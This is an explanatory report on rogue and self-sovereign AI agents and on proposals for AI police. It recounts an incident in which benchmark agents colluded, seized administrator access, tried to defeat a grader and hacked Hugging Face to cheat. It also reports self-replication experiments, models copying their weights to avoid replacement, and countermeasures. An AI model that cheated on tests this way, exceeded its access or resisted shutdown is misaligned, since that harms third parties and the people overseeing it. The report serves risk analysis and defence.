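# AI police against rogue AI agents, and the risk of handing over control for protection

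## Rogue AI agents and the proposal for AI police

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps towards a goal, such as running programs, sending messages or spending money. A rogue agent does this outside human control, in ways its developers and users did not intend. Some writers on AI policy expect rogue agents to become a lasting feature of the internet, and some researchers have proposed using other AI agents, under human direction, to find and stop them. This report calls these agents AI police. Critics worry that AI police might lose to rogue agents, or that they might win and end up with powers that people could not take back.

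Most current agents consist of a model and the software around it, called a harness. The model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, the large set of numbers that training produces. The harness passes the model's output to other programs and returns the results to the model. The weights are stored as a file, and anyone with that file, a harness and powerful enough chips can run a copy of the agent that works as well as the original.

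As a last resort, a company can dependably stop a rogue AI agent by cutting the power, but only while the sole copy runs in its own data centre. Yoshua Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, pointed out that an AI system on one computer could replicate itself on any number of others it can reach, and that the copies could pool what they learn. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, conclude that defenders cannot contain a spreading agent at any single point, so they must disable every copy. If the agent also pays for its own computing, it can keep running even if a sponsor loses interest and stops paying.

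### Rogue, self-sovereign and domesticated agents

People use "rogue" in several senses. Bengio used "potentially rogue AI" only for autonomous systems that could do catastrophic harm to a large fraction of humanity. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, uses "rogue deployment" for any set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR's sense is more useful for thinking about AI police, which would have to act long before a catastrophe.

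The AI policy writer Dean Ball, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, distinguishes rogue AI agents from sovereign ones. A sovereign agent pays its own bills, and its weights are not stored in any single place where a human could shut it down. An agent can be rogue while running entirely on its developer's machines, and a sovereign agent can obey the law and support itself by selling services. An agent can also become sovereign without escaping. Ball reports meeting people, some of them well funded, who intend to release swarms of sovereign agents on purpose.

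Ball takes his list of traits from Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, a paper co-written by the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song. It gives four:

- Operational independence: the agent performs its tasks without real-time human oversight.
- Resource autonomy: it obtains and spends enough money and computing to keep going without a fixed human sponsor.
- Persistence, which Ball calls "distributed presence": it can move or copy itself between computing providers, so that no single actor can easily shut it down.
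- Adaptive capability: it changes its methods and tools as conditions change.

Qu and colleagues arrange these in levels. At the lowest level, an agent depends on a sponsor, who can end it by revoking its credentials. At the second, the agent funds itself but still runs on a particular host, so anyone who shuts down the host also shuts down the agent, however much money it has. At the third, it survives through copies of itself. At the fourth, it also revises its own strategies and code. Qu and colleagues deliberately consider only agents that keep the goals their developers gave them, so a fully self-sovereign agent might be doing exactly what its developer asked. Partial examples already exist, including Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social-media account and a cryptocurrency wallet. Qu and colleagues consider most of these fragile because they typically depend on a single source of income,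 issuing meme coins.

An AI agent is domesticated while people control its training, copying and use. The Human Progress essay *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* borrows the term from biology and treats human control over reproduction as the mark of domestication. Breeders decide which dogs mate, whereas house cats mostly choose for themselves and are only partly domesticated. Animals that escape and regain their autonomy are feral. Today's AI systems are domesticated by this test, because people decide which models to build and release. The essay is a reply to Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who argues that competition between companies and militaries already works as natural selection and will favour selfish systems. The reply is persuasive only while people control the copying, and a self-replicating agent would end that control.

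The test also does not determine temperament. The essay acknowledges that dogs still bite after thousands of years of breeding. It nonetheless proposes that docile AIs guard humanity, though against hostile aliens and asteroids rather than other AIs.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke without instruction into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The two fullest accounts are OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For the METR investigation, two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises.

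The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. In each task, an agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to capture a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes, closed computing environments without direct internet access. To measure the models' full ability, it ran the test without the filters that block dangerous cyber work in its products. Some of the tasks probably had no solution. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

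OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but their sandboxes shared a service called Artifactory, from which they fetched software packages. Agents had been misusing it since May. That month, an agent in training lacked a file and left a note on Artifactory asking any agent that had it to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own. In late June, agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory. A monitoring alert on June 27 led staff to this activity, and the on-call responders advised that the test run did not need to stop. A week later, the agents' traffic knocked the service offline. OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed cyber testing on July 7.

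The next day, agents found a new way to leave messages, using folder names. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this message board by July 13. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to compute the flag for any task. They held off submitting it because they had inferred from the published ExploitGym paper that the grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. Hundreds of agents tried to defeat this check, which, as METR understands it, OpenAI had never built. One acted as coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. Others, with little budget left, volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but might help the rest.

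The attack grew out of this work. On July 10, by METR's account, one agent found valid Hugging Face credentials that were publicly available online and shared them with the others. Early the next morning, the same agent discovered how to upload a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers return unrelated data. By the afternoon, about 700 agents were taking part. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in. According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from having access to one server to having administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

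OpenAI and METR disagree about what the agents were looking for. In its first public statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) described models searching Hugging Face's database for test solutions, and its August report gave the same explanation. METR concluded that they mainly sought clues to how the grader worked; many had already decided that their tasks were impossible. OpenAI reviewed the agents' step-by-step reasoning for its own report and gave METR roughly 1,300 transcripts that included it. METR's investigators could not read it all, and they left much of the analysis to instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators noticed no lying by these instances but were not confident that they would have caught it. In both accounts, the agents were cheating on a test. The agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical,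 but joined it anyway, partly from a general inclination to help their "peers".

Hugging Face's security team, using its own AI agents, detected the intrusion and cut off access on July 13. Many of the attackers' runs had already stopped by then, for reasons METR could not establish. OpenAI did not know that its agents were behind the attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It was alerted only on July 19, when a monitoring tool flagged odd activity inside its own research systems, which agents had also broken into. Some of these agents ran on a different model and had picked up key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, which let them make themselves administrators again.

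On July 20 OpenAI linked the two incidents. It stopped the ExploitGym runs, disabled 311 repositories that had served as message boards, and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By July 23 it had locked up the weights of the responsible family of research models and reported that the models were shut down. However, it found one more version still running and shut that down on July 29.

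In Ball's terms, these agents were rogue but not sovereign. He writes that they did not copy their weights, seek replacement computing or take any other step that would help them survive a shutdown. The models ran on OpenAI's hardware, and somebody could have unplugged it. METR's investigation cannot confirm Ball's account for the whole episode, because the break-in to OpenAI's own systems after July 13 was outside its scope. Still, the outcome fits METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which held that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust. METR expected that robustness to grow.

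Agents at other companies have behaved similarly. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* relays METR's account of agents at Anthropic escaping sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and of dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

### Agents that copy themselves

METR had described a more dangerous case two years earlier. Its 2024 "Rogue Replication Threat Model", as Air and colleagues summarise it, treats autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat. This makes sense because an ordinary cyberattack has a perpetrator who can be arrested and an ordinary malfunction has an operator who can fix it, while a replicating agent may have neither.

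*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines replication as an agent deploying a complete, working copy of itself, including its weights, application code and runtime environment, on other machines without human supervision. Researchers approached that standard in stages. In early tests, they gave the agent access to the target computer, and a freely downloadable model could usually copy itself there. Other researchers split the task into parts, such as obtaining computing power or copying out weights, and found that a leading model could do most of the parts separately.

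In May 2026, Air and colleagues reported that agents had completed the whole sequence of breaking into a machine, installing a model there and starting it. The best downloadable model succeeded in a third of attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%, compared with 6% for a version Anthropic had released nine months earlier. Opus 4.6 had no access to its own weights, so it installed another model's. In one trial, the copies kept spreading on their own, reaching machines in the United States, Finland and India in under three hours before the researchers ended the experiment.

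These conditions were easy, since the researchers told the agents to replicate and each target had one simple flaw and no other defences. The tests therefore measure ability and give little evidence of whether an agent would try to replicate unasked. However, earlier experiments that Air and colleagues cite found that models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere when told they would be replaced. The Hugging Face agents broke through a real company's defences but did not try to replicate, and the threat in METR's model requires an agent to do both.

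Developers have given replication less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic dropped it from the thresholds that trigger one tier of stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays a release.

### What it costs to stay alive

Most malicious software multiplies almost for free, but every running copy of an advanced AI model needs chips, electricity and cooling that somebody has to pay for. Hyperdimensional calls this a fortunate fact, and Ball regards it as the only limit on replication that is intrinsic to AI. Other limits would have to come from people and their institutions.

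Qu and colleagues write the limit as a break-even condition. Over some period, say a week, a self-funding agent needs

expected revenue ≥ model running costs + outside tools + cloud machines + transaction fees + failed attempts.

In April 2026, Qu and colleagues judged that agents still struggled to meet it. They cited, among other evidence, a 2.5% success rate on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects. That figure comes from a 2025 paper that tested older models, so it is a poor guide to what agents can earn now. It also doesn't measure profit, since an agent can finish a job and still spend more on computing than the client pays. Qu and colleagues expected the difficulty to delay self-funding agents rather than prevent them, because an agent only needs to make a profit in some narrow line of work, and more such work becomes profitable as models grow more efficient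 and computing gets cheaper.

Ball expects competition among agents to push the pay for such work down to subsistence level, and he suspects that many will turn to crime for better margins. He says he does not know whether the resulting population would be small or vast.

Stealing computing power loosens the limit further. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, the copies ran on machines that the agents had broken into, so the victims would pay for the computing. But the downloadable models that succeeded each needed at least one data-centre graphics chip in the researchers' set-up, which rules out most home and office computers as hosts. The cost of computing therefore limits how many rogue agents there can be. Nobody has managed to estimate that limit, but defenders can try to tighten it.

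How much pressure defenders must apply depends on the other condition in Qu and colleagues' paper, which is that a lineage of agents persists when it starts new copies faster than anyone removes them. If defenders remove ten copies a day and the agents start eleven, the lineage grows. Defenders can slow the copying by cutting off money and computing, or they can find and remove copies faster.

### The proposal

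The case for AI police starts from that race. Domesticated agents would have authority to find, restrain and remove rogue agents, and could work faster and in greater numbers than human defenders. People would set the rules, direct the work and keep the power to correct the police or shut them down. Hendrycks's "AI Leviathan", a coalition of cooperating AIs that keeps any single AI from dominating, is one version of AI police.

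Would AI police work? Would relying on AI for protection lead people to choose, step by step, to hand over control? If so, could they take it back?

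## The argument that only AI could police rogue AI

Supporters of AI police usually argue by elimination. Rogue agents are coming, they reason, and every other defence falls short. The argument has four steps:

1. Some rogue agents will exist that nobody can simply switch off.
2. People alone are too slow and too few to stop them.
3. Other remedies fail, or cost more than anyone should pay.
4. Therefore people need AIs to defend them.

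Steps 1 to 3 are empirical claims, and any of them could be false. Step 4 is vague because the defending AI could be a program that flags suspicious activity for an engineer, or an agent that breaks into computers on its own authority.

### LeCun's specialised defender

In early 2016, Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, proposed using a narrow AI to defend against a malevolent one. *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces his Facebook post in full. LeCun wrote that engineers already knew how to build machines with superhuman skill in one narrow domain, such as a $30 toy that beats its owner at chess, but not how to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. If somebody built a malevolent AGI, he argued, other people would need only a narrow AI "whose only expertise and purpose is to destroy the nasty AGI".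 He expected the narrow AI to win, given equal computing power, because it would put all its resources into the fight while the AGI spent some of its own on taking over the world.

LeCun marked the post as not really serious, so Muehlhauser, a former director of a research institute concerned with AI risk, did not address the proposal. But LeCun kept returning to the idea, and in 2023 he called it an "AGI police". He has also likened the defenders to law enforcement rather than an army, with jurisdiction over AI systems but not people.

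His reasoning has two gaps even if the computing power is equal. First, a rogue agent does not have to fight and expand at once. It can hide or defend itself first and pursue its other aims later. Second, chess has a fixed board and fixed rules, whereas an AI hunting a rogue agent would have to read unfamiliar code, search unfamiliar machines and guess at its opponent's plans. A specialist in this work may need abilities almost as general as those of the agent it hunts.

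It is also hard to limit a police agent's authority to AI systems. In the replication experiments by Air and colleagues, the copies ran on computers that the agents had broken into. To remove such a copy, a police agent would have to delete files on somebody else's machine, perhaps without the owner's knowledge.

### Hendrycks's AI Leviathan

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, proposed a coalition rather than the single specialist LeCun imagined. His premise is that making each AI safe does not make a population of AIs safe. Agents with different goals obstruct one another, and agents with the same goal can still produce a result that none of them wanted. Hendrycks cites the economist Thomas Schelling's model of housing, in which neighbourhoods can become highly segregated even though every resident wants some diversity. He expects many AIs pursuing their own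 goals to end up, by default, in something like the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's "state of nature", a condition without government in which everyone has reason to fear everyone else.

Hobbes proposed that people hand power to a common authority, the Leviathan, in exchange for protection and order. In Hendrycks's version, AIs, assisted by people, band together against any AI that tries to exploit the rest.

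He takes this mechanism from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm. Among capuchin monkeys, as in many other species, the strongest male rules the group. Humans also seek to dominate, but they resist domination by others. According to Boehm, they succeed partly because weapons let a weak person defeat a strong one, and partly because groups unite against anyone who tries to rule them. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the many hold down the strongest.

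Hobbes's subjects set up a sovereign above themselves and cannot lawfully take their power back, whereas Boehm's groups have nobody above them, and the people who restrain one bully can later restrain each other. Hendrycks combines the two models, with AIs that delegate their power, as Hobbes's subjects do, but also keep one another in check. Boehm's model is better for anyone who might later want to withdraw the coalition's authority.

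Hendrycks writes that a Leviathan, a coalition of AIs, could enable AIs to "domesticate other AIs" and create an ecosystem that regulates itself. But domestication, in the sense introduced earlier, means human control, and if the coalition domesticates other agents, people control those agents only as far as they control the coalition. Hendrycks accepts that the coalition cannot be fully independent of humans, since its members might otherwise collude against people, and that it would be useless against an agent more powerful than all the others combined.

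The comparison with human groups has another weakness. The groups Boehm described restrained bullies to protect themselves, but an AI Leviathan would protect people, most of whom would contribute little to its strength. Hendrycks concedes that humans do not have much to offer advanced AIs in return.

He does not claim that AI is the only defence, since regulation and incentives could help prevent a malicious AI from arising. But once one exists, he writes, laws matter little unless someone can enforce them, and a Leviathan is the best protection. He wants developers to build the means for AIs to cooperate openly now, because safety is hard to add later. The internet's designers built it as an academic tool without security in mind, and decades of patches have not made up for that.

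### Can people prevent rogue agents?

LeCun proposed the remedy but doubts the first step of the argument. A commenter on *Transcript and brief response to twitter conversation*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes him calling it preposterous to think that intelligent systems will inevitably want to take over or will destroy humanity through negligence. He wrote that they would have to be "specifically designed to do so" and that developers would obviously design them not to.

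The July 2026 attack is evidence against part of LeCun's argument, since nobody at OpenAI designed its agents to break into Hugging Face. The agents showed no wish to rule anybody, so he could still be right about takeovers. But an agent can do serious damage outside human control without wanting to take over, and the case for AI police depends only on that possibility.

OpenAI could at least shut those agents down. Ball thinks that agents nobody can shut down are inevitable, and that at least some of them will be rogue. He argues that customers pay for some of the traits that make an agent self-sovereign, and that others probably come with greater intelligence and the ability to work on long tasks. An agent with a long-term objective has reason to protect its money, computing and copies, because losing them would hinder the objective. Better alignment might make one company's agents less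 inclined to break away, but nobody can impose it on every developer. Ball does not expect a ban on freely downloadable models to help either, and thinks people might even want more such models for self-defence.

The AI researcher David Krueger argues instead for enforceable international limits on AI capabilities. These could be modeled on controls on weapons of mass destruction, where governments restrict inputs such as fissile material. The corresponding input for AI is advanced chips. Governments could track who owns the chips, monitor shipments, use location features to catch smuggling, and make developers guard the weights of their most capable models. Agents need costly hardware to run, which limits how far they can copy themselves and also means inspectors can count the hardware.

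Part of this disagreement is about politics. Ball writes that self-sovereign agents were impossible to avoid given how little strategic thought governments have put into AI, but governments sometimes change course after a scare. Hendrycks points out that rival countries have cooperated on nuclear proliferation well enough to stop several states from building the bomb. However, a thief who obtains one file of model weights can run as many copies as there are chips for, whereas a stolen warhead can't be copied. A control system that misses a few thefts would therefore do less good against AI than against nuclear weapons.

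Ball's points are strongest against a ban that has to stop every enthusiast with a downloaded model, because nobody can recall the weights that people already have. They are weaker against a cap on capabilities. If the operators of most of the world's large data centres observed a cap, the strongest rogue agents would be less capable than otherwise, and defenders would need less power to deal with them. Some rogue agents will probably exist whatever governments do, but governments can still influence how capable and numerous they become.

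### Are people too slow and too few?

The July attack is the best evidence that people could not keep up alone. Hundreds of agents spread through Hugging Face's servers within hours, and both the security team that detected them and METR's investigators relied on AI. OpenAI took more than a week to learn that its agents were responsible.

In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues describe a crisis exercise they ran for RAND, an American research organisation. About a week of game time passes before anyone attributes an attack to uncontrolled AI agents. The designers chose the timeline, so the delay only suggests what they found plausible, but it is close to what happened at OpenAI.

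Judgment, as well as speed, was a problem in July. OpenAI's responders knew of the agents' misbehaviour two weeks before the attack, in time to prevent it, but they misjudged the danger and saw no need to stop the test. A faster defender would have helped only if it had judged the danger better and either persuaded the staff or had the authority to overrule them. Giving an AI that authority is a much larger step than having it monitor logs.

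Stopping a rogue agent involves noticing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. People are worst at noticing, since no team can read 70,000 messages and files as they arrive. Carrying out a decision can also require more speed or work than people can manage, but much of it does not require an agent. A firewall, for example, blocks traffic in a fraction of a second by following fixed rules. People may be quick enough to make the decisions, especially if they have agreed in advance what evidence justifies a shutdown. So the speed of rogue agents is a good reason to automate detection and routine responses, but a weaker reason to take people out of the decisions.

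### Electromagnetic pulse

People could attack something that all the copies depend on, such as electronics or the internet, instead of chasing the copies. Vox points out that killing a rogue AI might require killing large parts of the internet, and quotes a RAND scientist, Michael Vermeer, complaining that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities". Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, worked out what some of these options would involve. He assumed an extreme case in which a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat. He chose options that might have global reach and that the United States could conceivably carry out alone and at short notice.

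One option is to detonate nuclear warheads high above the ground so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. The most useful part of the pulse is its first, very fast burst, which induces high voltages in wires and antennas. At its peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, the burst induces 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, enough to permanently destroy small components.

Covering a large area at that strength is difficult. More powerful warheads add little, because the field stops growing at about the peak value, and higher explosions cover more ground but more weakly. A warhead must generally explode below 100 kilometres to produce a peak-strength field at ground level, and at those heights the field exceeds three-quarters of its peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer therefore estimates that it would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations to cover an area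 the size of the contiguous United States, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. The detonations could not all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs an unknown amount of time to recover between them.

The AI might survive an electromagnetic pulse. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field tenfold, masonry and concrete also weaken it, and many modern devices have some protection against static electricity. Large data centres, the most likely targets, may be well shielded by their construction. Vermeer thinks the real effect probably can't be known without setting off a pulse. The electricity grid is more vulnerable, so the pulse might cut off the AI's power, but it would also cut off power to the people fighting the AI. If the AI had shielded robots or could restore itself from backups, the attack might hurt its opponents more than it hurt the AI.

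Other nuclear powers would also have trouble telling the attack from a first strike and might respond in kind. If the authorities knew which data centres to target, they could cut the power to them instead.

### Shutting down the internet

An internet shutdown would avoid the nuclear risk. Its purpose would be to stop the AI from making more copies of itself and to keep existing copies from coordinating. Vermeer considers attacks on routing, the domain name system and physical connections.

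The internet consists of many separately run networks, which use the border gateway protocol to announce which addresses they can reach. If the largest carriers all withdrew these announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But there is no published list of those carriers, most are probably based outside the United States, and monitoring systems would probably detect the change and trigger an automatic reversal. A capable AI might also set up its own routes through smaller and private networks.

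The domain name system translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations operate its 13 root servers. Nine are based in the United States and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, which makes the system an easier target for a single government. If the root servers were shut down, local copies of the records would keep many lookups working for a while, but after about a day most would fail and people would struggle to reach most websites. But a program can store numerical addresses and use them directly, so losing domain names might hinder a rogue AI less than the people hunting it.

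The most thorough approach is to disconnect the hardware. There are more than 1,000 active internet exchange points, the sites where networks link up, and more than 600 active or planned submarine cables, which reportedly carry over 99% of intercontinental traffic. Traffic is concentrated enough that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most of it. Disconnecting the rest would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and near-unanimous international agreement. Satellites, domestic lines and the private links of large content companies would still carry some traffic.

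Even a successful internet shutdown would not remove any copies of a rogue AI that were already running. People would have to find those copies without the internet, while the shutdown disrupted financial systems, public safety, traffic control and military operations.

Vermeer gives good reasons not to rely on either the pulse or the shutdown, but he does not show that every remedy except AI fails. He deliberately leaves out non-technical measures and local ones, such as splitting up networks or cutting power to data centres. He also assumes that governments would have no time to coordinate with other countries. He thinks that if they had planned together beforehand, they could respond quickly in many places at once and do less damage.

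Most rogue agents would also not justify a nuclear detonation or a global shutdown. Against a group of agents that funds itself through fraud, for example, the alternatives to AI police are ordinary measures such as freezing accounts, fixing security flaws and seizing servers. These could work well enough if the agents are few or not very capable.

Vermeer also considered AI tools and judged them more likely to work than the pulse or the shutdown, though he called them highly speculative. This gives some support to the argument for using AIs as defenders. But he concluded from the lack of reliable countermeasures that people must prevent such a crisis from ever occurring, which is closer to Krueger's position than to Ball's.

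### Would threats work?

States often deter attackers by threatening to punish them, which takes far fewer resources than stopping every attack. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, argues that deterrence might not work on a powerful rogue AI. Deterrence requires an opponent that notices a threat, weighs the consequences and changes its behaviour to avoid them. An uncontrolled AI might not share human incentives. Once it could copy itself and secure its own computing power and energy, economic sanctions, legal liability and even military force might have little effect.

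Ball gives some reason to doubt this. If capable agents tend to protect their money and computing, they have something to lose. He proposes giving agents persistent identities, so that institutions can freeze the assets of criminal agents and shut them out of the legitimate economy while lawful agents go on trading. An agent that could earn money legally would then have a reason to do so. Copying weakens the threat of punishment, however, because the loss of one copy does little harm to the others. To deter them, the authorities would need to be able to punish the whole lineage.

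The agents in the July attack expected a grader to fail them for cheating. Instead of solving the tasks honestly, they looked for ways to defeat the grader, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. The prospect of failing was a kind of threat, and it changed how they cheated and arguably made matters worse. This is a single case, and the agents' tasks were often impossible, but it suggests that threats are risky when agents can attack the system that would catch them.

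Deterrence can still reduce the number of rogue agents, even if it has no effect on the agents themselves, because threats work on people. Governments could make it a crime to release self-sovereign agents on purpose, and some of the people who have told Ball they plan to do so might reconsider. Vermeer did not study deterrence, but he expects it to be an important part of any overall strategy.

Generous and colleagues do not conclude that AI police are necessary. They recommend monitoring, which includes studying rogue AI on a computer cut off from other networks. They also want better secrecy, because developers currently train AI on public discussions of how to detect and counter it, which the three compare to giving an adversary one's war plans. Finally, they recommend preparing dedicated response teams and resources in advance.

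### From AI tools to AI police

If the first three steps are all true, some rogue agents cannot be switched off, people cannot keep up with them unaided, and the other remedies are inadequate. Defenders would then need AI tools, but not necessarily AI police with the authority to act on their own. A tool could search for signs of copied weights, trace stolen computing power or recommend which accounts to freeze, and a person could approve each action.

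The proposals are mostly cautious on this point. LeCun asked for a narrow AI with one purpose. Vermeer uses "AI tools" to mean narrow models whose makers have removed or restricted the models' ability to act as agents. Hendrycks wants people to stay involved in the Leviathan.

The case for autonomous police also assumes that a defender that waits for human approval will lose. This might be true if review is too slow. Suppose AI tools find 1,000 copies of a rogue agent each day, but the 20 officials who approve removals can each review only 30, so they approve 600. If the agent starts 700 new copies a day, it keeps spreading, even though removing all 1,000 would shrink it.

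Letting the AI remove copies without approval would solve this, but so would hiring four more officials, which would raise the total to 720. The officials could also approve removals in bulk, with one order for all copies that have the same weights. Bulk orders keep people in charge of the main decision, but they work only while the copies remain recognisable. If the agent alters its weights or disguises its software, someone must judge whether each new program falls under the order, and there is again pressure to leave that judgement to an AI.

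Vermeer considers the same difficulty for "hunter/killer AI", his term for an AI that would spread through networks to find and remove a rogue one. He suspects that it could not compete without the independence that the rogue AI has, and that this independence might be incompatible with human control. But he notes that it could use whole data centres while the rogue AI had to find computing power wherever it could, and that this advantage might make up for the restrictions.

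## How AI police would identify, cut off and remove rogue agents

No AI police force exists yet, but researchers have proposed most of its parts. Defenders would have to detect and identify a rogue agent, cut off its computing power and money, and remove its remaining copies. People could keep control of some decisions at every stage, if they have time to make them.

An invented case helps to show which decisions are involved and how much time there is to make them. A small firm sets up an agent, built on a freely downloadable model, to sell bookkeeping online and keep the business profitable. The firm closes and nobody switches the agent off. The agent finds that false invoices bring in more money than bookkeeping. Qu and colleagues think that even agents set up for harmless purposes could drift into crime this way. On the Monday when somebody first notices the fraud, 40 copies of the agent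 are running, 25 on rented cloud machines and 15 on servers it has broken into. The agent starts two more copies each day.

### Detection and attribution

Detection begins with records that companies already keep, such as logins, network traffic, payments and orders for computing power. Defenders can also set out decoys, such as fake servers and passwords that no honest user would touch. An AI system could search the records and any activity on the decoys for suspicious patterns and raise an alert. Investigators then have to establish who or what carried out the actions, and on whose authority, which is called attribution.

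*AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026), a white paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, explains why agents make attribution harder. Investigators usually trace an action to an account, a device or an internet address, and from there to an owner. But an agent may log in once and perform thousands of actions across several services, hand work to other agents and move between machines. It may also work for several people at once. Even with a complete log, investigators might not be able to tell whether a person ordered an action, the agent chose it, or somebody had hijacked the agent.

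Smith and colleagues ran RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In each two-hour session, participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. In the first of two turns, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who launched it. In the second, the officials learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents have spread around the world and are taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

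The four groups had 50 participants in total. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, and the others were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. The third group included only one official, while the fourth consisted entirely of officials.

Participants wanted to know who the attacker was because their preferred responses to each possible attacker were incompatible. If China had launched the attack, they would treat it as an act of war and try to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had launched it, they would want a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If the attacker was a rogue AI, they would need China's help at once to lock down networks before it spread further.

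The exercise cannot show which response would have worked, since RAND wrote the scenario and no participant played the rogue agents or China. It is better evidence of what officials would want to know and how they might act before they knew it. Participants said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action. This is dangerous if the attacker is a rogue agent, because the government might retaliate against a country whose help it needs. Officials could also mistake a government's attack for a rogue AI's, since a government that had launched one would have good reason to blame a rogue AI.

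Defenders can take some steps before they know who or what is behind an attack. RAND's participants listed steps that made sense whoever was responsible, including strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. Tang and Saadé also note that defenders can often isolate systems, fix flaws and revoke access without knowing the source of an attack. Hugging Face's security team did roughly this in July 2026, before OpenAI knew that the intruders were its own agents. Attribution matters more for retaliation, punishment and other steps that are hard to undo.

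Police agents could also help with attribution. Tang and Saadé describe agents that would continuously compare records across companies and countries, trace who had delegated work to whom, and offer human investigators likely explanations. RAND's participants also wanted the ability to capture copies of a rogue model and study them quickly. They were unsure whether the government could do this alone, because private companies have most of the expertise and the owners of the affected networks hold much of the evidence.

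An attacker can mislead this kind of investigation by planting false clues or imitating somebody else's habits. Existing automated methods are also largely untested against AI attackers, because researchers developed them using records of past attacks by people. Even a good method gives only a probability. Tang and Saadé warn that nobody has agreed how much evidence should justify action, so officials might do nothing, or escalate on a guess.

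In the invented case, a payment company's monitoring agent notices on Monday that hundreds of small businesses have paid similarly worded invoices, and it holds the payments within minutes. A person can release them later if the alarm is false, and short delays are common enough that this one need not alert the sender. A human investigator must then decide whether a gang or a rogue agent sent the invoices. She might leave some of a gang's accounts open to gather evidence for arrests, but with a rogue agent there may be nobody to arrest, and watching gives it time to spread. She takes three days to decide. By Thursday there are 46 copies of the agent, 30 on rented machines and 16 on hijacked servers. Getting the answer right is worth six extra copies, but three days would be too long if the agent doubled every hour.

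### Ball's identity scheme

Attribution would be easier if agents carried identities that others could check. Ball wants every agent to have a persistent, unique identifier, which he compares to the Social Security number an American child receives and keeps for life. Human users would need identifiers too. When an agent acts for a person, everyone it deals with should be able to see that it belongs to that person, and in many cases the law would require this.

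A self-sovereign agent would have an identifier not tied to any person, so that businesses could blacklist it and institutions could freeze its assets if it committed crimes. Even if it obeyed the law, Ball would restrict what it could do in the physical world. For example, he does not want such agents to be allowed by default to buy up and bulldoze the houses on his street.

Ball opposes banning all self-sovereign agents because a ban would shut them out of lawful work and push them towards crime. He compares this to the War on Drugs, which he thinks worsened many of the harms of the drug trade. The comparison works only if lawful work is attractive to agents, and crime could still pay more than the subsistence income Ball expects them to earn.

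The threat of frozen assets might deter an agent even when fraud pays more than lawful work. Suppose an agent can earn $100 a week lawfully or $150 by fraud, and fraud puts its savings at risk. If it has saved $1,000, fraud stops paying once the chance of losing those savings in a given week exceeds 5%. If it has saved only $200, the chance has to exceed 25%. The threat would therefore deter an established agent more than a new copy with little saved.

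### Other proposals for agent identity

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose similar machinery but put more weight on the people and companies responsible for agents. Their proposal has three parts:

- Identity binding checks the identity of a person or company and links it to an agent or to the agent's actions.
- Certification vouches for facts about the agent, such as which tools it can use or how much autonomy its user has authorised.
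- An agent ID identifies one running instance of an agent, with its own history, memory and tools, and can carry the other information.

An ID could also link an agent to any helpers it creates. Investigators would need this link if the agent split a harmful job among them so that each piece looked harmless.

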